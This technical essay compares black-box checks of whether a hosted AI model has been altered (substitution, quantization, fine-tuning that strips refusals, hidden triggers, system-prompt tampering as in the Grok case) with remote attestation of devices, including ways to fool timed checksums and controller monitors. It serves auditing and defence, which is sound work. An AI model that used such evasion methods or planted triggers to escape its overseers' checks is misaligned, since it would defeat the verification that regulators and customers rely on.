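# Checking a served AI model for tampering by querying it: a comparison with remote attestation of devices

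## What it means to check a served model from outside

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, and customers send it text and get text back over a network. A customer, an auditor or a regulator may have approved one version of the model, but none of them can inspect the machine to see whether the provider still runs that version. Computer security engineers face an older form of this problem when they check whether a distant device, such as a sensor or a pump controller, still holds the software its maker installed. They call the procedures for doing this remote attestation, and some of these procedures work without any special chip in the device. Whether those would also work for hosted models depends on assumptions that are easier to defend for a small device than for a data centre.

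A fairness audit of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shows how hard it is to identify a change in a served model from outside. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports the audit, which in September 2025 sent 5,400 requests to the version named gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Each request contained the same startup pitch and asked whether to invest and how much; only the founder's name, gender and university varied. A year later, Facchini sent byte-identical prompts to the same model name. In 2025, founders with French names had received 0.30 standard deviations more money than those with white American names, but in 2026 the gap was zero. The advantage of an elite university had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37. Neither change is significant on its own under the strictest statistical correction, but a joint test of nine such effects gives p = 0.005, and a repeat five weeks later detected no further change. So something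 had probably changed behind a name that should denote a fixed version. Facchini could not determine what, because the answers fit both a change in how OpenAI serves the model and a different model behind the name.

Ordinary software is usually easy to identify, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. An audit of a device's firmware cites a hash, a short string that is computed from the file and changes when the file does. A model's name only routes a request to a service. The provider assembles that service from weights, system prompts, filters, settings, hardware and serving software, and updates each on its own schedule. For a time, OpenAI returned a field meant to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis sent 11,600 requests with fixed settings to the same GPT-4.1 version in the spring of 2026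 and got 163 different values, the most common in 8.4% of answers. The field therefore cannot substitute for a hash, though the variation is not evidence that the weights changed, because OpenAI has not documented exactly what the field means. *Silent Updates* (2026) surveyed nine model developers and identified no complete chain at any of them from a published safety evaluation to the version that answers requests.

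### From weights to an answer

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given input it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the server converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them (this is sampling), appends it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula for the probability of token i:

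$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, the top token's probability rises to 87%, and at T = 0, by convention, the server always picks the top token. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability at T = 1, which is −0.41 for the top token here.

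Customers send prompts to an endpoint, the network address of a hosted model, and endpoints differ in what they return. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 returned log probabilities on request, but only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The others return only text, so a verifier has to estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times. Estimating a probability near one half to within five percentage points takes roughly 400 answers.

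### The vocabulary of attestation

*Remote Attestation*, a review of the field by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), describes two parties: a trusted verifier, which does the checking, and a prover, the remote device, which malware may already control. In the usual exchange, the verifier sends the prover a random challenge. The prover computes a digest, a short summary, of its memory together with the challenge and returns it. The verifier knows what the memory should contain and checks the digest against that. Because the challenge is fresh, an infected device can't pass the check by replaying a digest it recorded before it was infected.

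*A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* formally requires that an honest prover be able to produce a token that convinces the verifier, and that two different device states have at most a negligible probability of yielding the same token. Many designs meet this requirement with a hardware-protected secret key. The software-only methods don't use one. Some measure how long a checksum of the device's memory takes, and another compares a controller's outputs with those of a trusted copy of its program.

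The roles in remote attestation transfer easily to hosted models. The server behind the endpoint is the prover, a prompt is the challenge, and the verifier judges the answer against a reference, which is a trusted source of correct answers. Judging a system by its outputs, without reading its memory, is called behavioural attestation. The formal requirement does not transfer, because a model's answers aren't designed to depend on every weight in the way that a digest is designed to depend on every byte of the memory it covers. Many different models will give the same answer to "What is the capital of Peru?", for example. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a black-box audit of hosted models, states explicitly that its method is not remote attestation.

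### What can change behind the name

Wu and colleagues split a provider's claim into five parts: the model family, the exact version, the numerical precision, the sampling and serving settings, and the behaviour of the interface, such as how it formats calls to outside tools. A provider, or an intruder on its machines, can depart from any of them.

The crudest alteration is to serve a different model, usually a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to pass requests on to official models, and found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. It studied three closely and found evidence that some of their endpoints did not serve the model they named. *FARE* (2026) deals with providers who replace an image generator after it has passed an audit. Some replacements are openly documented. Facchini records that Google routed requests for gemini-3.7-flash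 to gemini-3.8-flash from 8 October 2026, so customers who missed the notice were using a new model under the old name.

Other alterations keep most of the model. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and computing time but changes the answers somewhat. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples, and someone might use it to remove the model's refusals. A backdoor, or hidden trigger, changes the model's behavior only when a particular phrase or pattern appears in the prompt. An insider or a compromised supplier could plant one.

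Changing the system prompt, the text that the operator places ahead of every user's message, does not change the model's weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (Newsday, 2025). *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

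Any of these can affect all requests or only some. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) separates substitution, where every request goes to the wrong model, from dilution, where only a fraction does.

Many deviations are mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, investigated complaints about poor benchmark scores and traced a large share of them to wrong sampling settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also reports that results from outside hosts often differed markedly from those of the official endpoint. The programmer Simon Willison observed that even users who know a host's numerical precision can't predict how well the model will perform there. An audit by prompts may catch such errors as well as fraud, but the auditor can't tell from the answers which of the two it caught.

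### Same weights, same function, same answers

"This is the approved model" can mean three things of very different strength. It can mean that the served model's weights are identical to the approved model's. It can mean that the two models behave identically on every possible input. If they sample their answers, this means they give every answer with the same probability. Or it can mean that the two models behave alike on the inputs somebody has tried.

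Identical behaviour does not imply identical weights, and a very small network is enough to show it. ReLU is a function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

$$f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+3)$$

Now swap the two neurons, or leave them in place, double everything in the first layer and halve the weights of the second.

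| Network | First-layer weights | First-layer constants | Second-layer weights | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | −1, 3 | 3, 5 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 2 | 3, −1 | 5, 3 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Doubled, then halved | 4, −2 | −2, 6 | 1.5, 2.5 | 3 + 10 = 13 |

The outputs agree at every other x too. Swapping only reorders a sum, and doubling works because ReLU(2t) = 2 ReLU(t). The three files would still have three different hashes. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and each neuron can have its own scaling factor. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that for a fixed ReLU architecture, reordering and positive scaling are the only transformations that preserve the outputs, among sufficiently regular maps that apply to all weight settings at once.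 *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists two more that change the size of the network: duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or inserting a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero. Reordering also works for all other activation functions, but scaling fails for some, such as tanh.

No set of prompts, however large, can establish that two models have identical weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs. Deng and colleagues note that researchers who reconstructed ReLU networks by querying them could recover the weights only up to reordering and scaling. For most purposes this hardly matters. A regulator who cares what a model does has no reason to object if a provider reorders its neurons without changing its behavior, and a hash of the weights would raise a false alarm. The limit matters to someone whose approval covers the weights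 file itself.

The more serious gap is between all possible inputs and the tested inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. One prompt on which the answer probabilities truly differ is enough to disprove identical behaviour, but a thousand matching prompts prove nothing about the untested ones, which could include a hidden trigger. Wu and colleagues define their ideal condition as agreement on all challenges in all time windows, and state that their finite audit does not test it directly.

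A model can give different answers even when its weights are unchanged. The system prompt can change them, as Grok's did, and other permitted settings can matter as much. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent in nine configurations that an honest provider might use, such as with reasoning switched on or off, with different system prompts, or at 8-bit precision. They measured how far its behaviour moved from the default. Three of these legitimate configurations lay at median distances of 4.6 to 13.5 on their standardised scale, while three models with altered weights lay at only 1.7 to 3.1. A verifier who treats distance from the default as a sign of tampering would therefore flag those three configurations before the altered models. To give the verifier a fixed target for comparison, the approval has to name the permitted settings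 as well as the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) makes the same criticism of audits that rely on a single reference deployment.

Even with every setting fixed, a served model can give different answers to the same prompt, because computers round and the order of additions therefore affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and batch size can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes an experiment in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City",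 and they diverged further after that. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size had no effect, all 1,000 answers were identical, though a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of graphics processors also affect the output. A verifier of a hosted model therefore has to decide how much disagreement is normal, rather than look for an exact match as with a device's checksum.

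### Where the correct answers come from

Every such comparison needs a reference, and a verifier can get one in three ways.

If the developer has published the weights, the verifier can download them and run the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this case, in which the companies being audited host open-weight models. Running the model oneself requires the least trust in other people. The verifier must trust that the download is the approved file, which a hash can confirm, and that their own software runs it correctly with the settings the provider is allowed to use. Kimi's experience suggests that mistakes in running the model are easy to make. Running it can also be expensive. Wu and colleagues cite the official guide for Kimi K2, under which the smallest installation for long inputs needs 16 data-centre graphics processors. Many customers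 use a host to avoid that expense.

To check a reseller or cloud host serving a closed model, the verifier usually compares its answers with those from the developer's own endpoint. This requires trusting the developer, and Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that the reference endpoint is authentic and does not collude with the company under test. The reference endpoint must also stay unchanged during the comparison, which the GPT-4.1 case gives reason to doubt. The method cannot check the developer itself, since comparing an endpoint with itself on the same day tests nothing. The verifier must also take care when collecting the reference answers. *Forty Questions* (2026), an audit in which 92 of 96 endpoints identified as the model they claimed, built its profiles through a gateway's default routing, so some profiles may contain answers from the endpoints it flagged.

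A verifier with no weights and no second endpoint can still record an endpoint's answers today and compare them with its answers to the same prompts next month. Chauvin and colleagues did this every hour for more than four months, sending the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. They wrote to some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two replied that they could not share details, and two did not answer.

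A verifier who uses a record of this kind has to trust its first entry. If a host has served a 4-bit version since it opened, the baseline describes the 4-bit version, and every later comparison will pass. The record is more useful when the auditor makes it during the approval, because the approved model is then whatever model answered that day. Even so, a later match links the endpoint only to the system the auditor examined, which may not be the one the provider described.

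## Checking a device's memory with a timed checksum

For a small device, the verifier can usually get a perfect reference, since the maker of a sensor knows every byte of the program it installed. In the simplest check, a keyed hash, the verifier sends a random key as the challenge and the device returns a hash of that key together with its memory. But nothing forces the device to hash the memory it actually runs. Suppose an attacker has altered 500 bytes of the program and saved the original 500 in an unused part of memory. When a key arrives, the altered program computes the hash using the saved bytes in place of the altered ones, and treats the space where it saved them as empty. The device returns the correct hash while still running the attacker's program.

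Some devices prevent this with a protected part of the chip that computes the hash and that other software can't change. Cheap devices often lack this part, but the substitution requires extra work, which takes time.

### SWATT

Seshadri and colleagues published SWATT (software-based attestation) in 2004. The device must do a long calculation in which any substitution slows every step, and must finish by a deadline that only the unaltered calculation can meet.

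The verifier sends a random seed and starts a clock. The device feeds the seed to a pseudorandom generator, which turns it into a long, irregular sequence of numbers that is always the same for the same seed. The device uses these numbers to pick addresses in its memory, and mixes the byte at each address into a running checksum. After hundreds of thousands of reads, it returns the checksum. The verifier runs the same calculation on its own copy of what the memory should contain, and accepts the device only if the checksum is right and arrived in time.

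The device reads its memory in an irregular order so that substituting the original bytes for altered ones takes longer. If it read from front to back, the attacker's program would need to intervene only twice, where the altered region begins and where it ends. With an irregular order, any read may land on an altered byte, so the program has to test every address before reading it.

Each step of the checksum needs the result of the one before. Designers often ensure this by alternating addition with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. For example, if four values all equal 1, working from left to right gives ((1 + 1) XOR 1) + 1 = 4, but splitting the job into two halves and combining them gives (1 + 1) XOR (1 + 1) = 0. An attacker therefore can't divide the calculation among several processors and combine their results at the end.

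The seed also has to be long enough that an attacker can't store all the answers beforehand. *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* (Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2012) describes a system for office PCs that used a 32-bit seed and a 24-byte checksum. A table of every possible answer would fill 96 gigabytes, more than an ordinary PC of the time could hold. Windows also loaded the software at a new address after each restart, so an attacker would have had to recompute the table each time.

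### The arithmetic of the deadline

On the 8-bit microcontroller that Seshadri and colleagues used, the inner loop had 16 instructions and took 23 clock cycles per read. An attacker who tests the address adds at least 3 cycles to each read, which makes the loop at least 13% slower.

The number of reads depends on how sure the verifier wants to be that the walk has visited every byte. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who keeps buying packets until they own every card in a set. With n bytes and m random reads, the chance that the walk misses a particular byte is (1 − 1/n)^m, which is at most e^(−m/n). Adding this up over all n bytes gives

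$$P(\text{some byte is never read})\le n\,e^{-m/n}$$

With m = 2n ln n reads, the right-hand side is 1/n. For 16 KB of memory, n is 16,384 and ln n is about 9.7, so the device needs about 320,000 reads, and the chance of missing even one byte is below 0.01%. With half as many reads, the device would miss one byte on average.

| Loop | Cycles per read | Reads | Total cycles | Time at 4 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
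| Honest | 23 | 320,000 | 7.36 million | 1.84 s |
| With the attacker's test | 26 | 320,000 | 8.32 million | 2.08 s |

At 4 MHz, the attacker's device answers 0.24 seconds late, and the delay depends little on how much memory the attacker changed. The checksum reads a single altered byte only about 19 times, but those reads are unpredictable, so the attacker's program must test all 320,000 reads for altered locations. A verifier who needs a wider margin can request more reads. Another million would add 0.75 seconds to the delay, but would also keep the device from other work for nearly 6 more seconds.

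The number of reads a timed checksum needs grows faster than the memory it checks. Sixteen megabytes is about 1,000 times as much memory as 16 KB but needs about 1,750 times as many reads. To keep the interruption near a tenth of a second, so that users wouldn't notice it, Kovah and colleagues had their timed checksum cover mainly its own code. Once that code has passed, it checks the program that measures the rest of Windows.

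### What the deadline depends on

The verifier turns a measured time into a statement about memory, and this works only if nothing else could have changed the time.

The verifier has to know the hardware, because an attacker who could run the chip 13% faster would make up for the time the extra test takes. Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, in *RealSWATT*, a 2021 system for connected devices, state that the core assumption of such schemes is that an attacker can't replace or alter the device. Timing also varies on hardware that hasn't been tampered with. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, built a timed check on a small ARM computer and found that overheating could slow a run by tens of milliseconds, while the attacks they wanted to catch added between 1 and 4 milliseconds. They recommend a fixed clock speed and a heatsink or fan.

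The device must also compute the answer itself. In a proxy attack, the infected device forwards the seed to a clean machine and passes the answer on as its own. Kovah and colleagues tried this with PCs on the same local network. A desktop that normally answered in 109.9 milliseconds took 111.5 when it forwarded the request to another of the same model. A slower laptop normally took 128.3 milliseconds but got its answer in 111.3 by forwarding the request to the desktop. If it had waited 17 milliseconds before replying, its timing would have looked normal to the verifier.

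Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann (2011), in *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions*, regard this kind of collusion as a general weakness of software attestation. The defences all involve monitoring the network. Kovah and colleagues point out that a PC busy with the checksum should not be communicating with any other machine, so traffic between it and another host in that tenth of a second is suspicious. RealSWATT sends all outside traffic through a gateway that checks for the frequent messages a helper would need. Both defences rely on someone other than the attacker controlling the network, which is reasonable to expect in a factory but much less so in a data centre whose operator is the suspect.

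The timing check also depends on the checksum loop being as fast as possible. If an attacker finds a loop that produces the right checksum in 20 cycles instead of 23, it can use the 3 saved cycles for the address test and still finish on time. Kovah and colleagues know of no way to prove that a loop is as fast as possible, and tuned theirs by trial and error. Modern processors make the problem harder because they carry out several instructions at once, so an attacker's added instructions may fit into slots that would otherwise be idle. Kovah and colleagues attacked their own system with a version of the spare-copy trick. Windows doesn't load the software at a predictable address, so the PC has to report where it is, and the altered program gave the address of a clean copy. In one part of the loop the attack needed 14 instructions where the unaltered code needed 5, but it slowed the whole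 answer by only 1.7%.

With margins that thin, the link between verifier and device matters a great deal. Kennell and Jamieson noted in *An analysis of proposed attacks against genuinity tests* (2004), the year SWATT appeared, that SWATT's designers had not considered sending the results over a network. Kovah and colleagues later tested this with 31 identical desktops across ten network links, with six switches and three routers on the way. Honest answers took about 111 milliseconds, and the attack added a little under 2. The attack was easy to see because the standard deviation of honest times was 0.44 milliseconds for one machine and no more than 0.14 for any other. They also set alarm limits from one machine's times and applied them to the others. No honest machine went outside the limits more than twice in a row, whereas an infected one does so repeatedly.

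That result holds for an office network with identical machines. Kovah and colleagues judged that over a wide-area network, a checksum would have to run for a prohibitively long time before the delay stood out from the noise. They tried timing the calculation inside the PC instead, using the clock of its Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in many PCs. Each check took about 1.3 seconds. Chips of the same model gave different readings for the same work, so each PC needed its own baseline. The chip's clock was also too coarse to reveal the 1.5-millisecond delay caused by a proxy.

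### Between the check and the use

A correct checksum returned on time shows only what was in memory during the check, but the verifier cares about what the device does afterwards. A device will pass if its malware removes itself before the check and comes back later. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Kovah and colleagues consider exploiting it the most effective kind of attack on timed attestation, ahead of proxies. They say the attacker must know that a check is about to start, have somewhere to hide that the check doesn't cover, and be able to return soon after it ends.

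If the attacker lacked even one of these, the attack would no longer be certain to succeed, but each is hard to take away. The checking code sits on the attacker's machine, so the attacker can place a jump just in front of it and always get a warning before it runs. One possible remedy is for the verifier to send new checking code each time, faster than the attacker can analyse it.

A checksum that covered all of memory would remove the hiding places, and this may be possible on a small device with fixed contents. On a PC, much of memory holds temporary data that a verifier can't predict, so the verifier has nothing to compare it with.

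Kovah and colleagues put most of their effort into preventing the attacker's code from returning after the check. Their checksum includes some of the addresses the processor will jump to when the check ends, so that an attacker can't redirect it without being detected. They then defeated their own defence by putting the attacker's code at the front of a Windows queue of postponed tasks, which the system starts to work through almost as soon as the check releases the processor. The attack was simple, and their checksum never detected it. They proposed running overlapping checks on several processors in random order, so that the attacker wouldn't know when the last one finished. An attacker could still wait a while before returning, but malware that records keystrokes would miss anything typed in the meantime.

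RealSWATT closes the gap by running the checksum continuously. The verifier sends each request before the previous answer arrives, so the device goes straight from one run to the next. Because the device isn't idle while messages travel, Wi-Fi delays matter less and malware has no time between runs to return. This depends on the device being unable to work on two runs at once, and Surminski and colleagues chose cryptographic functions that extra processor cores can't speed up.

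SWATT takes over the whole processor, so a syringe pump or an engine controller couldn't do its job while being checked continuously. RealSWATT therefore runs on a processor core that the device doesn't otherwise need. Surminski and colleagues put it on the ESP32, a popular, cheap microcontroller, and it detected an attack that changed the settings of a syringe pump. They also ran it on a smart plug, a smoke detector and a light bulb. Because the other core is left free, malware may run there during the check and could try to move to another part of memory before the check reads the part it is in.

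### The dispute

Researchers have argued about timed checks from the start. Kennell and Jamieson proposed a "genuinity test" for PCs, which mixed readings from the processor's internal state into a checksum of memory. Shankar, Chew and Tygar published attacks on it. Kennell and Jamieson replied that these attacks were run on a Pentium 4, although the test was built for the much older original Pentium, and that their critics had not counted the time an attacker needs to analyse and rewrite a test that changes each time. They also rejected a criticism by SWATT's designers, who had said that an attacker could change memory and escape detection half the time. They answered that this flaw would exist if the checksum read memory in 32-bit words, but theirs read single bytes.

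Such exchanges are hard to settle. An attack that defeats one implementation may not defeat a better one, and when an attack fails, someone may still find a faster one.

*On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) describes two generic attacks on software-based attestation, along with others specific to SWATT and to a related family of schemes called ICE. The researchers carried out all of them on commercially available sensors. One generic attack compresses the legitimate program to make room for malware, then decompresses it when the checksum has to read it. The other uses return-oriented programming, in which an attacker chains fragments of the legitimate code to do something it wasn't written to do. The malware can move out of the checked memory before the check, and these fragments of the approved program bring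 it back afterward.

Two of SWATT's designers, Perrig and van Doorn, replied in 2010 with a paper titled as a refutation. Kovah and colleagues cite it in saying that software attestation is meant mainly to verify code. They add that a scheme that verifies only the code, and not the order in which the processor will execute it, remains open to attacks between check and use.

Of the two generic attacks, the return-oriented one has held up better. Kovah and colleagues set the compression attack aside because Castelluccia and colleagues had admitted that it changes the timing, and a deadline should expose the extra time needed to unpack code during a timed loop. They took the return-oriented attack seriously. When they invited an outside group to attack their system, one member independently came up with a simpler form of it, which was part of the reason they added return addresses to the checksum.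 The critics of 2009 were right that a checksum of the code can be correct and on time while the attacker keeps control.

In 2013, Armknecht and colleagues set out to replace the cycle of attack and repair with conditions under which a scheme could be proved secure. Doku and Dinda summarise these conditions as incompressible memory, building blocks that behave like ideal random functions, and time bounds. Incompressible memory prevents an attacker from freeing space by compression, and a device's owner can come close to this condition by filling unused memory with random values. The condition on building blocks rules out shortcuts through the generator or the checksum. The proof holds for any device that meets the conditions, but it doesn't show that a particular chip meets them. Armknecht and colleagues did not build a working keyless system.

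### An attempt at unconditional guarantees

TrustCheckpoints, the system that Doku and Dinda built, replaces the improvised checksum with a polynomial for which Gligor and Woo had proved a minimum cost in 2019. The verifier sends random numbers, and the device computes

$$H(v)=\sum_{i=0}^{d}(v_i\oplus s_i)\,x^i \pmod p$$

Here the v's are the words of memory, ⊕ is XOR, p is a prime number, x is a random value, and the device derives the s's from k further random values. It evaluates the sum by Horner's rule, which needs one multiplication and one addition per word. Suppose the words after the XOR are 2, 3 and 5, with x = 4 and p = 7. The device starts with the last word and computes 5 × 4 + 3 = 23, which has a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. It then computes 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, which has a remainder of 3. The full sum, 2 + 12 + 80 = 94, also has a remainder of 3. As in SWATT, each step needs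 the result of the previous one.

Gligor and Woo proved that, on an abstract model of a computer, any program that returns the right value needs at least k + 22 words of working memory and (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles, except with a probability of at most 3/p. This gives a reason, which SWATT lacked, to believe that no attacker has a faster loop. The proof applies only to the model, so Doku and Dinda wanted to find out how closely real hardware follows it.

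Doku and Dinda's prototype checks 192 KB of fast memory on the processor chip. It reads the words in a shuffled order that covers each exactly once, which avoids the surplus reads of a random walk, and repeats this pass 500 times. To survive, malware has to keep swapping itself out for the original contents and back in, and whatever is swapped out can only be stored in slower memory outside the checked region. They tested the smallest case they could think of, a single word that the attacker swaps out and back once per pass.

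An honest run took 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.185 milliseconds. Swapping to the computer's main memory added about 4 milliseconds, and swapping to a faster region that the processor normally uses to talk to peripherals added about 1 millisecond. The smaller delay is only one part in ten thousand of the run time, compared with 13% for SWATT, but it is still more than five standard deviations.

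Doku and Dinda tried three statistical rules, all of which caught every attack run. They report false alarms for only one rule, at a rate of 9% in the harder case. The false alarm rates deserve some caution because there were only 50 runs of each kind, and zero false alarms in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of several per cent. Also, one rule flags any time outside the middle 95% of honest runs, so it should have flagged a few of the honest runs that defined it, yet its reported rate is zero. The separation between honest and altered runs is still convincing, and a verifier who doubts a result can repeat the challenge.

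A single pass over all 4 gigabytes of the board's main memory took almost 29 minutes. Doku and Dinda therefore suggest verifying the small, fast memory first, then having the code there hash the rest of the memory and erase any unused part.

The guarantee is called "unconditional" because it needs no secret key and no limit on the attacker's computing power, but it does depend on other conditions. The verifier must have physical possession of the device and time the check with a trusted microcontroller, attached over a link whose delay varies little. The clock speed must stay fixed, and the owner must have recorded beforehand how long the check takes on a clean device. Components that can write to memory without involving the processor, such as network cards, must be trusted or switched off, because they could otherwise put the malware back after the check.

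## Checking an industrial controller by its inputs and outputs

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and sends commands to pumps, valves and motors. It runs one fairly simple program in a continuous loop. Changing such a control system can do a lot of damage. The Stuxnet worm reached the control system of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. According to *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (2015), one version of the worm raised the pressure in the centrifuges and another made them spin erratically.

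A timed checksum such as SWATT needs checking code on the device, and adding it to a PLC usually requires access to the firmware, the built-in software underneath the control program. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2021) explain in *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* that manufacturers are unlikely to give that access. Older controllers also have no security chip to use instead. However, some recent Siemens firmware can compute checksums of the control program, and Genge (2017), in *Design, Verification and Implementation of a Lightweight Remote Attestation Protocol*, reports an integrity check running on a Phoenix Contact controller of a kind common in Romania's gas network.

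If the verifier can read the program out of the controller, the check can be simple. In *RapidAtt* (Athar, Aman and Sikdar, 2025), a trusted computer read random sections of the program every ten seconds and compared them with a stored original. Suppose the program has 16 sections, the computer reads one per check, and the attacker's code moves after every check. Each check has a 1 in 16 chance of finding that code, and 16 checks have a 1 − (15/16)^16 chance, or about 64%. The test controllers were Raspberry Pis, cheap general-purpose computers, running open-source control software. The method relies on the controller returning the code it actually runs. An attacker who controlled the firmware could return a clean copy, as in the attack on a keyed hash.

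Chen and colleagues check a controller without reading its program, by comparing the commands it sends with those its original program would have sent. They describe this behavioural attestation as weaker than the usual kind, because it can't detect a change to the code that leaves the commands the same. But it could catch an attack they cite by Garcia and others, who hid code in the firmware of Allen-Bradley controllers to alter outgoing commands. A checksum of the control program alone would miss that attack.

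### Building a stand-in for the program

Chen and colleagues worked with SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant built for security research. It makes up to five gallons of drinking water a minute in six stages, each with its own Allen-Bradley controller, and has 36 sensors and 30 actuators, such as pumps and valves. The first controller's program opens an inlet valve when the raw-water tank runs low and closes it when the tank is full. In their example attack, someone sets two values in this program to zero. The valve then stays shut and the tank may run dry, which stops the whole process.

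The researchers first translated the six control programs into Python to run them on an ordinary computer. This is fairly easy because a control program consists mostly of assignments and if-then conditions. They checked the translations against the real controllers. They didn't need to simulate the water, because each program's inputs fully determine its commands, wherever those inputs come from.

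The controllers have 1,747 input variables in total, and many have no effect on the commands. To find the ones that do, Chen and colleagues took a set of values from normal operation, ran the copy, changed individual values at random and ran it again. They kept every input that changed the commands at least once. These were the sensor readings, the actuators' current positions and the variables that record the controller's state. They dropped timers and variables that only raise warnings on the operators' screens.

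Next they filled the chosen inputs with random values, ran the copy and recorded its commands, repeating this up to 90,000 times for each controller. They trained a neural network on the results. The network's input for a tank is which of four marks the water has passed, from very low to very high, rather than the exact level. A smaller network converts the readings into these marks. The first controller runs one valve, which can be open, closed or moving, and two pumps, which can be on or off, so the network's output can be only one of 12 combinations. A network with two hidden layers, of 100 and 50 neurons, was large enough.

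The network would run on the plant's workstation or on a small separate computer that reads the same inputs as the controller. It would raise an alarm whenever the controller's actual command differed from the predicted one.

The Python copy could do this job too, without any prediction errors. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for using a network instead. The first is that it hides the control program from anyone who obtains the monitor. This protection may now be weak, because *Trace2ST* (2026) uses a language model to reconstruct controller programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs, and anyone who has the network can make unlimited recordings of this kind. The second reason, which they tested, is that an attacker would find it hard to change the controller's program and also manipulate the network into predicting the same wrong command.

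### Four hours of normal operation

Chen and colleagues ran the plant several times from different starting points, for about four hours in total, to cover all its normal states. They compared the predictions with the logged positions of the pumps one second later and of the valves 7 to 10 seconds later, since a valve takes about 8 seconds to open or close. Nobody was attacking the plant, so every mismatch was a false alarm. The last column of the table shows the number of wrong predictions per hour at each rate if the monitor made one comparison a second.

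| Controller | Accuracy on random inputs | False alarm rate on the plant | Wrong predictions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.0009 | 3 |
| 2, before retraining | 99.3% | 0.239 | 860 |
| 2, after retraining | not reported | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.004 | 14 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The network for the second controller was right on 99.3% of random inputs, but on the plant it was wrong almost a quarter of the time because it always got one combination of inputs wrong. That combination was rare among the random inputs but occurred often in normal operation. Chen and colleagues added 100 correctly labelled copies of it to the training data and retrained the network, and the false alarm rate fell from 0.239 to 0.0001.

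They seem to have measured the new rate on the same recordings that had exposed the mistake. The rate is therefore weak evidence that no other common situation would cause wrong predictions, although the recordings did cover all the normal states. The remaining rates are low for a laboratory, but some would be too high for a control room. Operators would soon ignore the third controller's alarms if it made 14 wrong predictions an hour. The mistakes probably come in runs, because a plant stays in the same situation for a while, so there would be fewer separate alarms than the rates in the table imply.

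### The 120 altered programs

To test detection, Chen and colleagues made 20 altered versions of each of the six programs, each with one random change. They ran each version and the original on up to 5,000 random inputs, and replaced any version whose commands never differed from the original's. For each of the 120 versions they kept, they collected 1,000 inputs on which the commands did differ. The network then predicted the correct command for all 120,000 inputs, and every prediction differed from the altered program's command, which they report as 100% detection.

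This test is much easier than it sounds, because the altered program's command was already known to be wrong on every one of those inputs. The network could fail only by making exactly the same mistake as the altered program. The Python copy would have scored 100% by definition. The experiment confirms only that the network is a good substitute for the copy, which the accuracy figures had mostly established.

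The selection also removed the alterations that would be hardest to find. If an alteration changes the commands on a fraction q of random inputs, the chance that it survives the selection is

$$P(\text{kept})=1-(1-q)^{5000}$$

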